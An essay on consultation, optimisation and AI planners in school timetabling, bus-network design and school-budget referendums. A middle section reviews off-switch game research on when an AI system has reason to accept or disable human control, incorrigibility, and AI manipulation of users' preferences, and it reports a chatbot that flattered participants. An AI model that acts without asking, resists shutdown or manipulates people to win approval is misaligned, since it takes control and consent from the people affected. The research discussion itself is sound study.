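The district can account for the objection by giving it a weight in dollars. If it treats a 7:50 start at Mill as equivalent to $20,000 of extra cost, plan 1 scores $1,020,000 and still beats plan 3, so the plan stays the same even though the district has counted the complaint. Mill's start time changes only when the weight is above $30,000.

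Nor can weights reach every plan. Take a larger district with three options:

| Plan | Yearly bus cost | Average change in start time |
|---|---|---|
| Full redesign | $10.0 million | 20 minutes |
| Compromise | $10.6 million | 12 minutes |
| Old timetable | $11.0 million | 0 minutes |

If each minute of average change is assigned a dollar value, the full redesign ranks first below $50,000 a minute and the old timetable ranks first above it. At $50,000 they tie at $11.0 million, while the compromise scores $11.2 million. No weight puts the compromise first, although it is cheaper than the old timetable and less disruptive than the redesign. If the average change is limited to 15 minutes, however, the compromise is the cheapest plan left. A district that let residents adjust only the weights could wrongly conclude that it had to choose between the full redesign and the old timetable.

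The school-boundary project in *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) took some of its weights from a survey. The paper lists as a limitation that the team did not fully explore how those weights affected the results. As with the bus depot, a small change in the weights can change which plan scores best.

Sometimes people object to something the program doesn't measure. An average change of 10 minutes across ten schools may mean that one school moves by 100 minutes and the other nine don't move at all. Families at that school object to the size of the change, as families did in Boston, and no weight on the average can properly capture that objection. The program needs a new objective, such as the largest change at any school. A parent with children at two schools may care most about the gap between the schools' start times, which somebody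 would also have to define and calculate. Adding a new measure usually means going back to the researchers, so the officials lose the independence that the spreadsheet gave them.

### Talking to the program

Drossman and colleagues wanted to know whether people could change a timetable by talking to a program built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used a reduced version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and 5,857 pupils. Each school could start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible timetables. The two overall objectives were to spread pupils across the three times, as a stand-in for bus costs, and to keep the average change small.

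Language models also played the people. The researchers wrote 109 utility functions, formulas that measure how much a person values each timetable. Each combined a preferred time for one school with limits on crowding and on the average change. One simulated parent might care mostly about a late start at one school, while a transport coordinator might care mostly about crowding. The characters did not reveal their formulas, and said things like "mornings are hard for families". Half spoke vaguely and half precisely. Each could also use a tool to check any proposed timetable against its own formula. For half of them, the tool showed only whether the plan was the best possible, and for the rest it gave details. Combining each formula with both ways of speaking and both kinds of tool made 436 simulated people, who talked to eight versions of the program in 3,488 conversations.

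The most structured version could fix or forbid a start time at a school, change the weight of an objective, put a limit on an objective, or remove a constraint. With this version, the simulated people reached the timetable that was best for them this often:

| How much they could say | Reached their best timetable |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting timetable) | 8.3% |
| One message | 16.7% |
| One message, with instructions to share everything | 26.3% |
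| A full conversation | 65.1% |

In the third row, even characters told to share everything did much worse than those who could see a plan and respond. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the characters were just saving information for later. The characters often raised a concern only when a proposal made it visible. A character might ask for a later start and then notice how many pupils would arrive at the same time. Boston's survey had asked parents for their preferences before there was a timetable to look at, and this result suggests one reason such answers predict so little.

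In one exchange, a simulated principal of Everett Middle School asked for a 9:30 start there and less disruption across the district. The program reported that with Everett at 9:30, the average change could not fall below 16 minutes. It offered to relax the limit on disruption, try 8:40 for Everett, or protect a particular set of schools.

The 65 per cent is probably too high for real people, because a real parent has no tool for checking whether a better timetable exists. The closest characters in the experiment spoke vaguely and had a tool that gave only yes-or-no answers. They reached their best timetable in 44 per cent of conversations. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. With GPT-5, the structured program did about the same as before (63.3 per cent), while a general-purpose chatbot with no special tools improved from 31.4 to 44.7 per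 cent.

A version that could write its own code could in principle have added an objective the designers had not thought of, but it also made mistakes that its users couldn't see. In another conversation with Everett's principal, it suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The principal agreed to go on, and the program then wrote code that let McCoppin, a preschool, drop out of the timetable. The four fixed tools made that error impossible, but none of them can add an objective. Unless a district keeps an expert at hand, it would have to choose between a program that may break the plan without users noticing and one that can't handle an unforeseen objection.

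The experiment does not test disagreement within a community. Each character had its own utility function and a separate conversation, and success meant finding the best plan for that character alone. If Mill's parent and Park's parent each use such a program, each may get a timetable that suits them very well but starts the other's child at 7:50. Drossman and colleagues leave conversations among several people with different interests to future work, and studies using simulated public meetings on bus routes have begun to examine them.

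### What stays fixed when people can explore

In the ten-school experiment, the characters cared only about things the model already measured. Real people care about other things too. Lo describes a later version of the school-zones project in which people react to feasible maps and a language model turns their comments into constraints. This is fairer than asking for preferences in advance, since people can see their options. But a comment affects the map only if it can become a constraint on the map, such as "Keep my street in the same zone as the library." A request like "Make the school at the end of my street better" may be more important, but it can't be turned into such a constraint.

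The calculation also depends on assumptions about how people behave, and ticking boxes in the tool doesn't reveal them to users. San Francisco had learned this from an earlier system. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) reports that the district introduced a matching algorithm in 2011 to assign pupils to schools, hoping for more diverse classrooms, but that by 2018 the school board had voted to redesign it. Families' preferences were divided by race and income, and the algorithm largely reproduced the division. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) traces the failure to the designers' assumptions about how families would use the system.

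A timetable could go wrong in a similar way. The ten-school model treats each school's enrolment as fixed. One purpose of the 2022 survey was to find out how much start times matter to families choosing a school. If they matter a lot, some families will move their children because of a new timetable, and bus costs will differ from those shown on the screen.

The district also sets limits before anyone uses the tool. State law would have let Lowell High School start at 8:30, but SFUSD required 8:40 so that the school would fit the three-slot pattern. Those ten minutes mattered to Jones, who had only fifteen between the end of school and the start of her shift. The district also kept the final decision. Families could try out many timetables but had no right to refuse the one it chose, so even with good software the process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

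Lowell's principal, Joe Dominguez, had a different idea for getting pupils out earlier, which a program that can only change start times could not have produced. He thought a single lunch period might eventually shorten the day by an hour or more, but pandemic distancing rules prevented the school from giving everyone lunch at the same time.

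## AI planners in simulated public meetings: what happens when no plan is approved

AGORA, the bus-network study by Cho and Wu, puts eight simulated residents in one meeting and lets them vote, so a plan can fail. In San Francisco's ten-school experiment, each conversation involved one simulated person.

Cho and Wu point to hearings that the Boston area's transit agency held on a new bus network in July 2022. Elected officials spoke first, then residents had a few minutes each, and most of them asked to keep their own route. The people who attend such hearings rarely represent the public, as in Boston's school dispute. Simulation lets an agency repeat the same hearing with different people to see whether a different plan would result, which it can't do with a real hearing.

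### How a simulated meeting works

AGORA keeps the street network, travel demand and route-planning software fixed, and varies only who attends the simulated meetings. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, plays both the planner and the residents.

1. The program draws eight residents from a pool of 64. Each has an income, an age, a home area, a usual way of travelling and a set of weights on the aims of the bus network. The draw can be representative or skewed, for example towards affluent older car owners or towards people who depend on buses.
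2. From a catalogue of published route plans, the program picks the one that best fits the group's combined weights. This is the starting point.
3. The planner proposes a set of twelve routes. A limit on edits keeps it from changing too much in one round.
4. The program calculates what the plan would cost passengers and the operator, and how many trips it would serve.
5. Each resident writes a criticism and gives a vote between 0 and 1.
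6. The planner revises the routes in response, up to three times within a round.

The meeting ends as soon as a plan passes every acceptance test in the same round, or after eight rounds if none does.

| Test | What the plan must achieve |
|---|---|
| Consensus | A mean vote of at least 0.55 |
| Service | At most 20% of trips unserved, counting any trip that needs more than two changes |
| Fairness in cost | No group's average passenger cost more than 10 units from the overall average |
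| Fairness in unserved trips | No group's share more than 25 percentage points from the overall share |
| Fairness in direct trips | No group's share more than 30 percentage points from the overall share |

The groups in the fairness tests include people of different incomes, disabled people and residents of different areas. The limits are loose enough that if 20 per cent of all trips go unserved, a plan can leave 45 per cent of one group's trips unserved and still pass.

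Cho and Wu ran the meetings on two standard test networks, with eight types of attendance and ten runs of each type. On the smaller network, which has 15 stops, 73 of 80 runs ended in acceptance, with rates of 90 to 100 per cent depending on who attended. On the larger one, which has 30 stops, only 25 of 80 did, with rates of 20 to 50 per cent. Most of the failures were caused by the service test, a fixed standard that does not depend on the simulated residents' opinions. For all eight types of meeting on the large network, the median final plan left more than 20 per cent of trips unserved, so most of these plans failed the test.

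The meetings improved the chance of passing the service test on the large network, where the starting plan narrowly failed every time. Their effect on the small network is harder to interpret, because the starting plan there passed without any discussion. After the meetings, the operator's cost had fallen by more than half, but passengers' costs had risen, and the share of trips needing no change of bus had dropped from 99 per cent to between 77 and 80 per cent. This happened even when the simulated residents were people who depended on buses. Cho and Wu describe it as a shift towards operational efficiency. Their comparison introduces the criticism, the votes and the planner's revisions together, so it can't show whether the residents asked for a cheaper network or the planner moved towards one unprompted. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a plan is what the simulated residents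 wanted.

### The plan that nobody approved

If no plan passes within eight rounds, AGORA returns its own best plan so far, not the existing bus network. Cho and Wu call this plan the "best incumbent", and the program chooses it by adding up penalties for the tests each plan failed.

The residents' refusal is only one of those penalties. Suppose the program adds up how far a plan misses each limit. One plan has a mean vote of 0.40 and leaves 20 per cent of trips unserved, so it misses by 0.15. Another has a mean vote of 0.60 but leaves 38 per cent unserved, so it misses by 0.18. The program would return the first plan, even though the residents rejected it and approved the second.

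A real agency that copied this rule would adopt a plan that had failed at least one of the agency's own tests. Residents could vote no eight times and still get new routes, because keeping the present network isn't a possible outcome. Boston's parents were in a much stronger position, since the old timetable stayed in force when the new one was dropped. The residents in AGORA do have some influence, because the planner revises the routes after hearing from them rather than resubmitting them unchanged. But a human planner under this rule would have little reason to concede much, like a council that is free to build at North once talks fail.

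The rule makes sense for a simulation, because researchers can compare runs only if every run ends with a plan. Cho and Wu offer AGORA as a tool for sensitivity analysis, which measures how much results change when one input changes. They say it is not a replica of real meetings and they don't intend it to replace public engagement.

They go further in one place, suggesting that agencies unable to get balanced attendance could use a representative simulated population as a safeguard. The evidence for this is thin. Representative meetings tended to produce fairer plans with fewer very bad outcomes, but the differences between types of meeting were not statistically significant. A simulated resident also can't lose a bus service, so its approval can't substitute for anyone's consent.

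Cho and Wu conclude from the failures on the large network that planners must set the thresholds separately for each network. That is reasonable, because a sparse network may have no plan that serves 80 per cent of trips. But it gives power to whoever sets the thresholds. If the agency raised the limit on unserved trips from 20 to 25 per cent after seeing the results, the median final plan would pass the service test in seven of the eight types of meeting, even though the bus service would be no better. An agency that wants to be bound by its tests would have to set the thresholds before it sees which plans fail.

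### How an average hides a refusal

The consensus test uses the mean vote, and a mean can pass when several residents reject a plan completely. If five residents vote 0.9 and three vote 0, the mean is

(5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0) / 8 = 4.5 / 8 = 0.5625

which rounds to 0.56 and passes. Three refusals are the most that the mean can hide. If four residents vote 0, the other four can all vote 1 and the mean will still be only 0.5.

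Other rules would treat the same votes differently. The second and third rules here are examples and not part of AGORA.

| Votes | Mean of at least 0.55 | No vote below 0.3 | Six of eight vote 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9, three at 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Eight at 0.5 | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The mean favours a plan that divides residents over one that everybody finds tolerable. A minimum vote does the reverse, but it lets any one resident block a plan, including someone who would block every plan. The third rule lies between the two. AGORA's fairness tests would catch a plan that served a whole group far worse than everyone else, which gives the three objectors some protection. But those tests measure travel, and a resident may object for a reason unrelated to her own journey, such as buses passing a primary school.

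A summary can also hide indifference. In a workshop for the Montréal thesis on public space, Mushkani collected 2,100 judgements comparing two versions of an image generator, one of them tuned to local preferences. The tuned version won 700 comparisons and the original won 300, but the most common answer, with 1,100 judgements, was neutral. By leaving out the neutral answers, a city could truthfully report that the tuned version won by 70 to 30 per cent. Mushkani argues that cities should record such disagreement instead of reducing it to one score. A bus agency could do this easily by publishing all eight votes next to the mean.

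### When a system has reason to accept a no

AGORA's planner returns to the residents because its designers wrote the procedure that way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a system that could avoid human control would have any reason to accept it.

Their game has one person and one system. The system aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The plan is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

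Suppose the plan is a new bus route. The system estimates a 0.6 probability that the route is worth +10 to residents and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Letting people refuse: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Asking is better because the people affected know which case they are in. They will approve the route if it helps them and refuse it if it doesn't, so the system gets the gain without the risk of the loss. In general,

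Gain from asking = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan worth U go ahead. The last term is the better of acting at once and doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, however confident the system is in its plan.

The result may not hold if people make mistakes. In the last column of the next table, people choose wrongly a quarter of the time, whether the plan is good or bad.

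| Chance that the route is good | Act at once | Ask people who never err | Ask people who err a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

When people are fallible, asking them is still best in the first row, but in the other two the system does better by going ahead without asking them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. An agency that is sure of its plan and thinks the residents have misunderstood it would reason the same way, but its confidence may be misplaced.

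One remedy is to build systems that are less certain about what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between a system too certain to defer and one so uncertain that it keeps asking and is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people reason imperfectly, a system will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. In that model, uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference.

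Even perfectly rational people may not be enough if the system knows things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is the old or the new type. All four combinations of operating system version and code type are equally likely.

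| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The user and the assistant want the same thing, yet the user does better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her. If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is then 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4.

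Planners and residents often each know things the other doesn't in this way. For example, the agency has the travel data, and residents know that the proposed stop floods every winter. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can tell the other everything it knows, the better-informed side can safely decide alone. Partial communication is less reliable and can even make the system defer less. This supports releasing the full data and model before a vote, where possible, rather than a summary.

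The game also depends on the designers specifying the system's uncertainty correctly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, credits Carey with showing that a system may still resist correction if they specify it badly. Carey's paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), calls for a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the designers had made large errors elsewhere. A legal veto is similar in that it stops a plan regardless of what the software estimates.

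Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. A system with another source, which could be a pool of simulated residents, might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

A public consultation also differs from the game in that it involves many people. Someone who loses her bus stop may refuse a route that is good for almost everyone else, so her refusal is evidence of her own loss but not of whether the town as a whole would gain. Another difference is that asking imposes a burden. In the second row of the earlier table, asking people who never err gains only 2, so the system would skip the consultation if the burden outweighed that gain. Residents bear part of this burden. *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (Overney, 2025)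 describes communities worn out by repeated requests for the same opinions, with no sign that anyone remembers their earlier answers.

The original game also ends after one decision. With more rounds, a system could use the time after a refusal to try to influence the people who refused.

### Changing the plan or changing minds

A system that runs the re-engagement itself can win approval by changing the plan or by changing residents' minds. If its designers reward it only for the level of approval, the reward does not favor changing the plan over persuading residents.

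*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want them. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The system's total score from influencing him is therefore negative after one round, zero after two and positive from the third. Limiting the number of rounds would remove this incentive, but not the incentive for manipulation that raises the score immediately.

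The difficulty is deciding which Bob the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a serious fault in each. Five of the answers apply readily to a consultation.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong in a consultation |
|---|---|
| Residents at each moment | Annoying people early on pays if it wins enough approval later |
| Residents at the end | Any change of mind counts as success, however the system achieved it |
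| Residents at the start | Nothing that they learn can count |
| Residents as they would have become without the system | A helpful explanation earns no credit |
| Every version of the residents, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

A vote held after the last meeting measures residents' views at that point, which gives a persuasive system the most freedom. The safest test would require a plan to be better than no plan according to both the views residents held before the consultation and the views they might come to hold. That might be too strict for a bus route, but it could suit a decision that is hard to reverse.

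Some influence is welcome. For example, a resident who wrongly thinks the buses will run all night should be able to learn otherwise. Carroll and colleagues point out that mathematics can't always be used to distinguish such influence from manipulation, because the same numbers can describe either Bob's conspiracy theories or a case in which the influence seems desirable.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much AI can change people's minds, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite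 debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching on the AI that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing errors, and they saw partners who made more false claims as barely more dishonest. A city could cap the length and speed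 of its system's replies, but each resident would still face a system that could match a trained debater.

The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. A vote held straight after the conversation would therefore measure opinion while the effect was near its peak, but the depot or bus lane might stay for decades. Waiting a few months before the vote would be a useful safeguard, unless the system kept talking to people in the meantime.

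These systems were instructed to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers discussing general policies. Residents defending their own street have more at stake and often know more. The AI systems' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

An agency could measure how much of a rise in approval came from a better plan. Suppose approval of a bus depot rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two rounds that an AI system conducts. The agency could then ask separate random groups of residents about both versions of the plan, some before they talk to the system and some afterwards.

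| | Approval before talking to the system | Approval after talking to it |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 40% | 55% |
| Revised plan | 45% | 60% |

In this invented case, the revision added 5 points of support and the conversation added 15, so the town could have gained most of the new support without changing anything about the depot.

### A consultation run by two chatbots

Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Townhall*, built a consultation of this kind and tested it on 200 people recruited online. Participants played citizens of a fictional city planning to redesign a street. The plan, based on a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland, would add bike lanes, trees and benches and remove some parking spaces. About half of the participants learned about it from text and pictures, and the rest from narrated 360-degree video. Before voting, they could talk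 to two chatbots, neither of which had the job of winning votes for the plan. Flo answered factual questions from a prepared set of information. Gustavo asked open questions, pointed out trade-offs and encouraged people to consider other points of view.

Participants' questions to the chatbots, Flo and Gustavo, revealed gaps in the official information. The material shown to participants followed the city's documents, which left out the cost and the construction time. Of the participants, 36 per cent asked Flo about the cost and 15 per cent asked how long the work would take. Others asked whether the new trees would take root and who would clear the leaves. The chatbots mostly kept to the prepared information, and about 60 per cent of participants found them moderately or very helpful.

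In the video group, 97 per cent of participants approved the plan, compared with 95 per cent in the other group. These figures are weak evidence about whether the chatbots changed minds, because there was no comparison group without access to them before voting. In the table above, the experiment fills only the cell for the original plan after a conversation. Some participants felt pushed. One complained that the system always favoured the project, and others compared it to a salesperson. Eight participants said, unprompted, that the chatbots flattered them or agreed too readily.

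In Lausanne, newspaper readers' comments on the real project were mostly hostile. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that the design of comment sections may explain part of the difference. A simpler explanation is that some commenters stood to lose a parking space, while nearly two thirds of the participants lived in the United Kingdom and none had anything at stake. The researchers call this the study's most important limitation and say a more divisive project would be a better test.

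Four participants opposed the plan throughout, one of them because he or she saw it as part of a World Economic Forum scheme to confine people to their neighbourhoods. Gustavo could not get any of the four to consider another view. The researchers write that their intervention "was not effective" for people with strongly negative opinions, and they think such people need in-person meetings. That may be sensible for dealing with a conspiracy theory, but the researchers treat continued opposition as a failure of the consultation, and a disabled driver who needs the parking space could oppose the plan just as firmly for a good reason.

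Hausladen and colleagues warn against using such systems to manufacture consent or to collect opinions that won't influence the decision. They also recommend tuning chatbots like Gustavo to challenge users more. That could help people think or wear down a plan's opponents, depending on whether the chatbot challenged supporters just as hard.

Participants could send proposals to the fictional city, but the plan for the street did not change during the experiment. Of the plan's six parts, parking drew the most disapproval, at 10.5 per cent. Hausladen and colleagues propose their method mainly as a way to test information before a city publishes it. Used this way, the method would add the missing cost to the brochure, but the plan would still remove the parking spaces.

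## School-budget referendums: asking voters again after a no

In many American states, a school district needs voters' approval before it can spend what its board proposes. If voters refuse, the board can usually ask again, with the same budget or a smaller one. No program ranks the options in these votes, but the board is in much the same position as a town council that wants its depot at North. The board makes a proposal, the people who would pay for it can reject it, and the board then decides what to ask them next.

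Districts publish the results of many school-budget referendums. In Wisconsin alone, voters have rejected 1,081 first requests for school money since 1990, according to Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Voters Approve Majority of Referenda Even as “Retry” Efforts Increase* (2025). A budget is easier to compromise on than a depot's location, because a board can cut a budget by as little as 1 per cent, while a choice between North and Centre can't be adjusted in small steps. Second attempts therefore probably succeed more often in school votes than they would with a building site.

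### Why a bad fallback helps the board

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the setter model, which explains how a board can get voters to approve a larger budget than they want. The setter is whoever has the sole right to propose a budget, such as a school superintendent. Voters can only choose between the setter's budget and the fallback that takes effect if they reject it, even if they would prefer a budget that is not on the ballot.

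Suppose a voter would like the district to spend 100, and a no vote would leave it with 60. If she dislikes spending 40 too much exactly as she dislikes spending 40 too little, she will accept any proposal up to 140. If the fallback is 90, she will accept only up to 110. For any fallback below her preferred budget,

Highest budget she accepts = 2 × preferred budget − fallback

| Fallback | Highest budget she accepts |
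|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 60 | 140 |
| 90 | 110 |
| 100 or more | Nothing above the fallback |

The exact figures depend on that symmetry. If she minds a shortfall twice as much as an excess, a fallback of 60 is as bad for her as overspending by 80, and she will accept up to 180. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level in either direction. This is enough to prove that when the fallback is below the middle voter's favourite level, lowering it further never lowers the budget the setter can win and will often raise it.

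The model makes other strong assumptions: there is a single vote, everybody takes part, and the setter knows what voters want and seeks the largest budget that will pass. The law fixes the fallback, so the setter can't change it. The result is the same whether or not superintendents are greedy, and Romer and Rosenthal point out that one may "quite sincerely believe" that schools matter greatly to the community.

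In one of their examples, which resembles the depot case, a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get them to approve. In AGORA, the fallback is one of the planner's own plans, so the planner doesn't need approval. More surprisingly, most voters can be better off if the school board may levy some tax without asking them, because the schools then have some money even after a no vote and the board can't threaten to close them.

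### Oregon and the threat of closed schools

Oregon came close to meeting the model's conditions. State law let each district raise an amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus 6 per cent for every year since. For many districts this came to little or nothing. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts had no permanent tax base and had to ask voters for money every year. Education Week (1989) reported that some of them had to close their schools because voters refused.

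Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a fallback budget below about $211 a pupil was too small to run the schools, which let boards threaten closure. Boards with fallbacks just below that line proposed budgets about 14 per cent higher than boards with fallbacks just above it, though the standard error makes anything from 4 to 25 per cent plausible.

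Above the line, the estimates don't fit the simple model. A fallback 10 per cent higher went with a proposal nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas the model predicts a lower one. A more complicated version of the theory, in which the board can't predict turnout, allows for this. Another possible explanation is that voters in districts that spent heavily in 1916 still liked spending on schools. Either way, the Oregon figures are better evidence for the power of threatened closure than for the smooth trade-off in the table above.

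The threat also depended on what voters knew. They behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 a pupil, did not exist. That aid would have continued after a no vote, and Ladha and colleagues calculate that if voters had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the closure line. The threat might have been much weaker if the ballot had stated how much the district could spend after a no vote.

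A later study of Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found the same pattern. It found that large districts used inadequate tax bases and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

In 1987 Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" that let a school district keep taxing at the previous year's rate if voters rejected its levy (the property tax it collects). Until then, the fallback when a levy failed was often zero or close to it. From 1987 until 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, compared budget votes before and after the change and found that the safety net "sharply limited" school boards' ability to win relatively large budgets by using the fallback as a threat. This is more persuasive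 than a comparison of rich and poor districts in one year, because the fallback changed while the districts stayed the same.

In May 1989 Oregon offered voters a bargain similar to one that Romer and Rosenthal had thought could benefit a majority. Measure 1 would have given the 100 districts permanent tax bases that could grow by up to 6 per cent a year without a vote. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*, 59 per cent of voters rejected it. The safety net may have contributed, since it had already removed the fallback that made the bargain attractive.

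### What repeated votes do

If a board may ask several times, it needs only one yes, while its opponents need a no every time. Suppose each vote has a 30 per cent chance of passing, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one yes in n votes is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 66 per cent for three votes and 83 per cent for five. A proposal that would lose more than two times out of three could thus become a likely winner without a change to a single line.

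Real votes aren't independent, because mostly the same people vote each time and a no is evidence of what they think. The next table compares three hypothetical states, each with 30 per cent of budgets passing at the first vote.

| Votes held | Every district has a 30% chance each time | Half the districts have 50%, half have 10% | 30% of districts always say yes, 70% always say no |
|---|---|---|---|
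| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 30% |

In the last column, asking again achieves nothing. Real districts probably fall somewhere between that and the first column. *Why Do School District Budget Referenda Fail?* (Ehrenberg, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2004) found that in New York, a defeat in one year makes a defeat in the next year more likely. Of the 24 districts there that lost their first vote in May 2025, at least three (13 per cent) lost again in May 2026, compared with 4 per cent statewide. This fits the finding, but three districts are too few to prove much.

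In Oregon, the pass rate rose from one vote to the next within a single year. It should have fallen if the only effect of each failure had been to leave the districts with the most hostile voters to vote again.

| Vote, 1971 | Districts voting | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | 62% |
| Second | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Third | 17 | 13 | 76% |
| Fourth | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Large concessions don't explain this. Of the 42 second proposals, 16 were identical to the first, three were slightly higher, and only ten were more than 2 per cent lower. On average, boards reduced their request from $985 to $973 a pupil after losing a vote.

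In Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), a board that can hold several votes first proposes a high budget, hoping for a friendly turnout, and cuts it after each defeat. The board may even open with a budget it expects to lose. In Oregon, the cuts were smaller than this theory had led Ladha and colleagues to expect. They were too small to measure with any confidence, and boards that had lost badly didn't clearly cut more than boards that had lost narrowly.

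Ladha and colleagues think the voters changed more than the budgets did. They cite a survey from a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged with higher turnout. The main difference was that more women with school-age children voted the second time. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose substantially, which suggests that some opponents switched sides as closure came nearer. Some may have been persuaded, but others had probably voted no to get a smaller budget and then learned that the board wouldn't offer one.

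### One more vote in New York

In New York, a school board whose budget is defeated in May can put the same budget or a new one to voters once more, on the third Tuesday in June, or adopt a contingency budget without a second vote. If the June vote fails, the board must adopt a contingency budget. The district may then collect no more property tax than it did the year before, and may pay only for what it needs to run the schools, keep people safe and maintain its buildings.

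This contingency budget is much like Oregon's safety net, so boards can't credibly threaten to close the schools. Boards still have reason to avoid it, Ehrenberg and colleagues explain, because it becomes the base for the following year's proposal, which makes it hard to restore what the district has cut.

A school budget needs a simple majority if it keeps to the state's cap on tax increases, and 60 per cent of the vote if it exceeds the cap. In June 2025, 24 districts held second votes and 21 of the budgets passed, as Heiser (2025) reports in *21 of 24 school budgets pass on revote*. Readers can tell from his account which budgets the boards had changed.

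| Second proposal | Districts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, above the cap | 2 | 1 |
| Revised, still above the cap | 4 | 4 |
| Revised to come within the cap | 11 | 11 |
| Revised, within the cap both times | 7 | 5 |

Twenty of the 22 revised budgets passed, compared with one of the two unchanged ones. The unchanged budget that passed was Germantown's, which fell seven votes short of the required 60 per cent in May and got 60.4 per cent in June. Two cases are too few to show how unchanged budgets usually do, and boards probably resubmit a budget unchanged only when it nearly passed the first time.

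The perfect record in the third row is also less impressive because those 11 districts, by coming within the cap, lowered the share of votes they needed from 60 per cent to just over half. A district that got 55 per cent in May could have won in June without changing anyone's mind. Others did have to win people over, such as Corning-Painted Post, which got only 42.1 per cent the first time.

Boards that revised their budgets did not always cut spending. Empire Center's *Two Dozen School Districts Are Returning to the Polls for Budget Revotes* describes how several boards changed their plans that June. Central Square, whose first budget lost by five votes out of 1,507, found $1.2 million in cuts. Mahopac kept its spending as it was and used reserves and extra state aid to avoid the tax increase in its first budget. Corning-Painted Post lowered its tax increase partly because a local company,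 Corning Incorporated, gave it $1.8 million.

New York voters rejected 29 school budgets and passed 645 in May 2026, according to *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (NYSUT, 2026), a fact sheet from the state teachers' union. Five of the 29 failed again in June, according to the union's *New Yorkers back public schools in state's budget revotes* (Belmont, 2026). The statewide count doesn't separate reduced budgets from unchanged ones, but local reports describe what some boards proposed.

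| District | Tax increase proposed in May | Tax increase proposed in June | Result in May | Result in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Nearly 2.9% | 2.5% | Lost by 24 votes | Won, 1,104 to 1,065 |
| West Canada Valley | 15% | 9% | 56.2% yes, needed 60% | Won, 460 to 221 |
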